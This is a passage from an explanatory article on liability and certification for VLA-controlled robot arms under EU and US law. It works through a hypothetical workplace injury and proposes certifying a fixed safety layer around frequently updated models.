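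The integrator might reply that it had entered 0.6 and that the factory changed the number later. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software and configuration, so the log should show whether that happened. If the log is missing, the integrator may also have breached this requirement.

| Party | What it would try to show in the EU | What it would try to show in a US suit |
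|---|---|---|
| Arm maker | The arm obeyed its limit, and the fault lay in the design of the whole robot | The arm was sound, and the maker took no substantial part in combining it with the VLA |
| VLA supplier | Its model was as safe as people could expect, and its instructions required separate protection | The same, and perhaps that its software is not a product |
| Integrator | It set the right limit, and somebody else changed it | It took reasonable care, or it sold a service and not a product |
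| Worker who gave the instruction | The request was normal use | Workers' compensation law usually bars the suit |

The VLA supplier could also be liable. The colleague could argue that a model shouldn't respond to the word "quickly" by swinging an arm past someone's hand, and could ask the court to order the supplier to disclose its test results. If both the supplier and the integrator are liable, the colleague can collect the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide the cost.

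The worker's instruction matters least, because the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to cope with reasonably foreseeable human errors, and asking a robot to hurry is barely an error. National law, not the Product Liability Directive, governs the liability of the worker and the employer. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays the injured person, who generally can't bring claims against the employer or colleagues unless they acted intentionally.

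In the United States, workers' compensation would likewise pay without proof of fault and usually prevent a suit against the employer. The colleague could still sue the three companies. In many states, a plaintiff claiming defective design has to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a controller that automatically lowers the speed when someone is near. The typing error would support a separate negligence claim against the integrator. The colleague could demand internal documents before trial, but the technology's complexity would not create a general presumption in the colleague's favor. In many states, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, and a company may have to pay only its own share.

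The blame would shift if the integrator had set the speed limit correctly and the arm, moving at 0.3 metres a second, had cut the colleague with an open box cutter. The speed limit would be irrelevant, and the dispute would be about whether the VLA should have left the blade alone and whether the integrator should have let the robot handle blades at all.

### Can anyone certify a model that changes every month?

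Critics of certification argue that it can't keep up with AI models. A certificate from an outside body lasts up to five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A model updated monthly would go through 60 versions in five years. If an assessment took three months, the certified version would be three versions old when the certificate arrived.

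Testing has the same problem. A PL d claim needs three million failure-free hours, and a developer would need about 4,100 robots running day and night to complete them between monthly updates.

European Union law doesn't require a new risk assessment for every software update. Manufacturers are expected to cover the updates they foresee in their original assessment. An unforeseen change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates or increases a risk and also requires certain new protective measures. Whoever carries out such a modification becomes responsible as a manufacturer. An update that makes a robot arm clumsier without requiring a new guard may not qualify. The rules therefore allow monthly updates without ensuring that they are safe.

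Manufacturers can best answer the critics by certifying a fixed protective layer, such as a laser scanner and a separate speed controller, and letting the model change behind it. The rules suit this arrangement. When a machine contains a self-learning safety system, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery requires an outside assessment of only that system. A safety component that has passed doesn't need a second assessment when a manufacturer builds it into a robot.

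A fixed safety layer can still protect people less well after a model update. If the new model commands dangerous movements ten times as often and the layer misses the same share of them, ten times as many get through, even though the layer performs as certified. An update could also lead the robot to pick up sharp tools that the integrator never tested.

A certificate for the layer should therefore state how often the model may issue a dangerous command that the layer has to stop, and which objects the robot may handle. The developer then has to show only that each new model stays within those conditions. If the limit is one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, showing that a model meets it takes about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous command, which 100 robots behind fences could complete in 30 hours.
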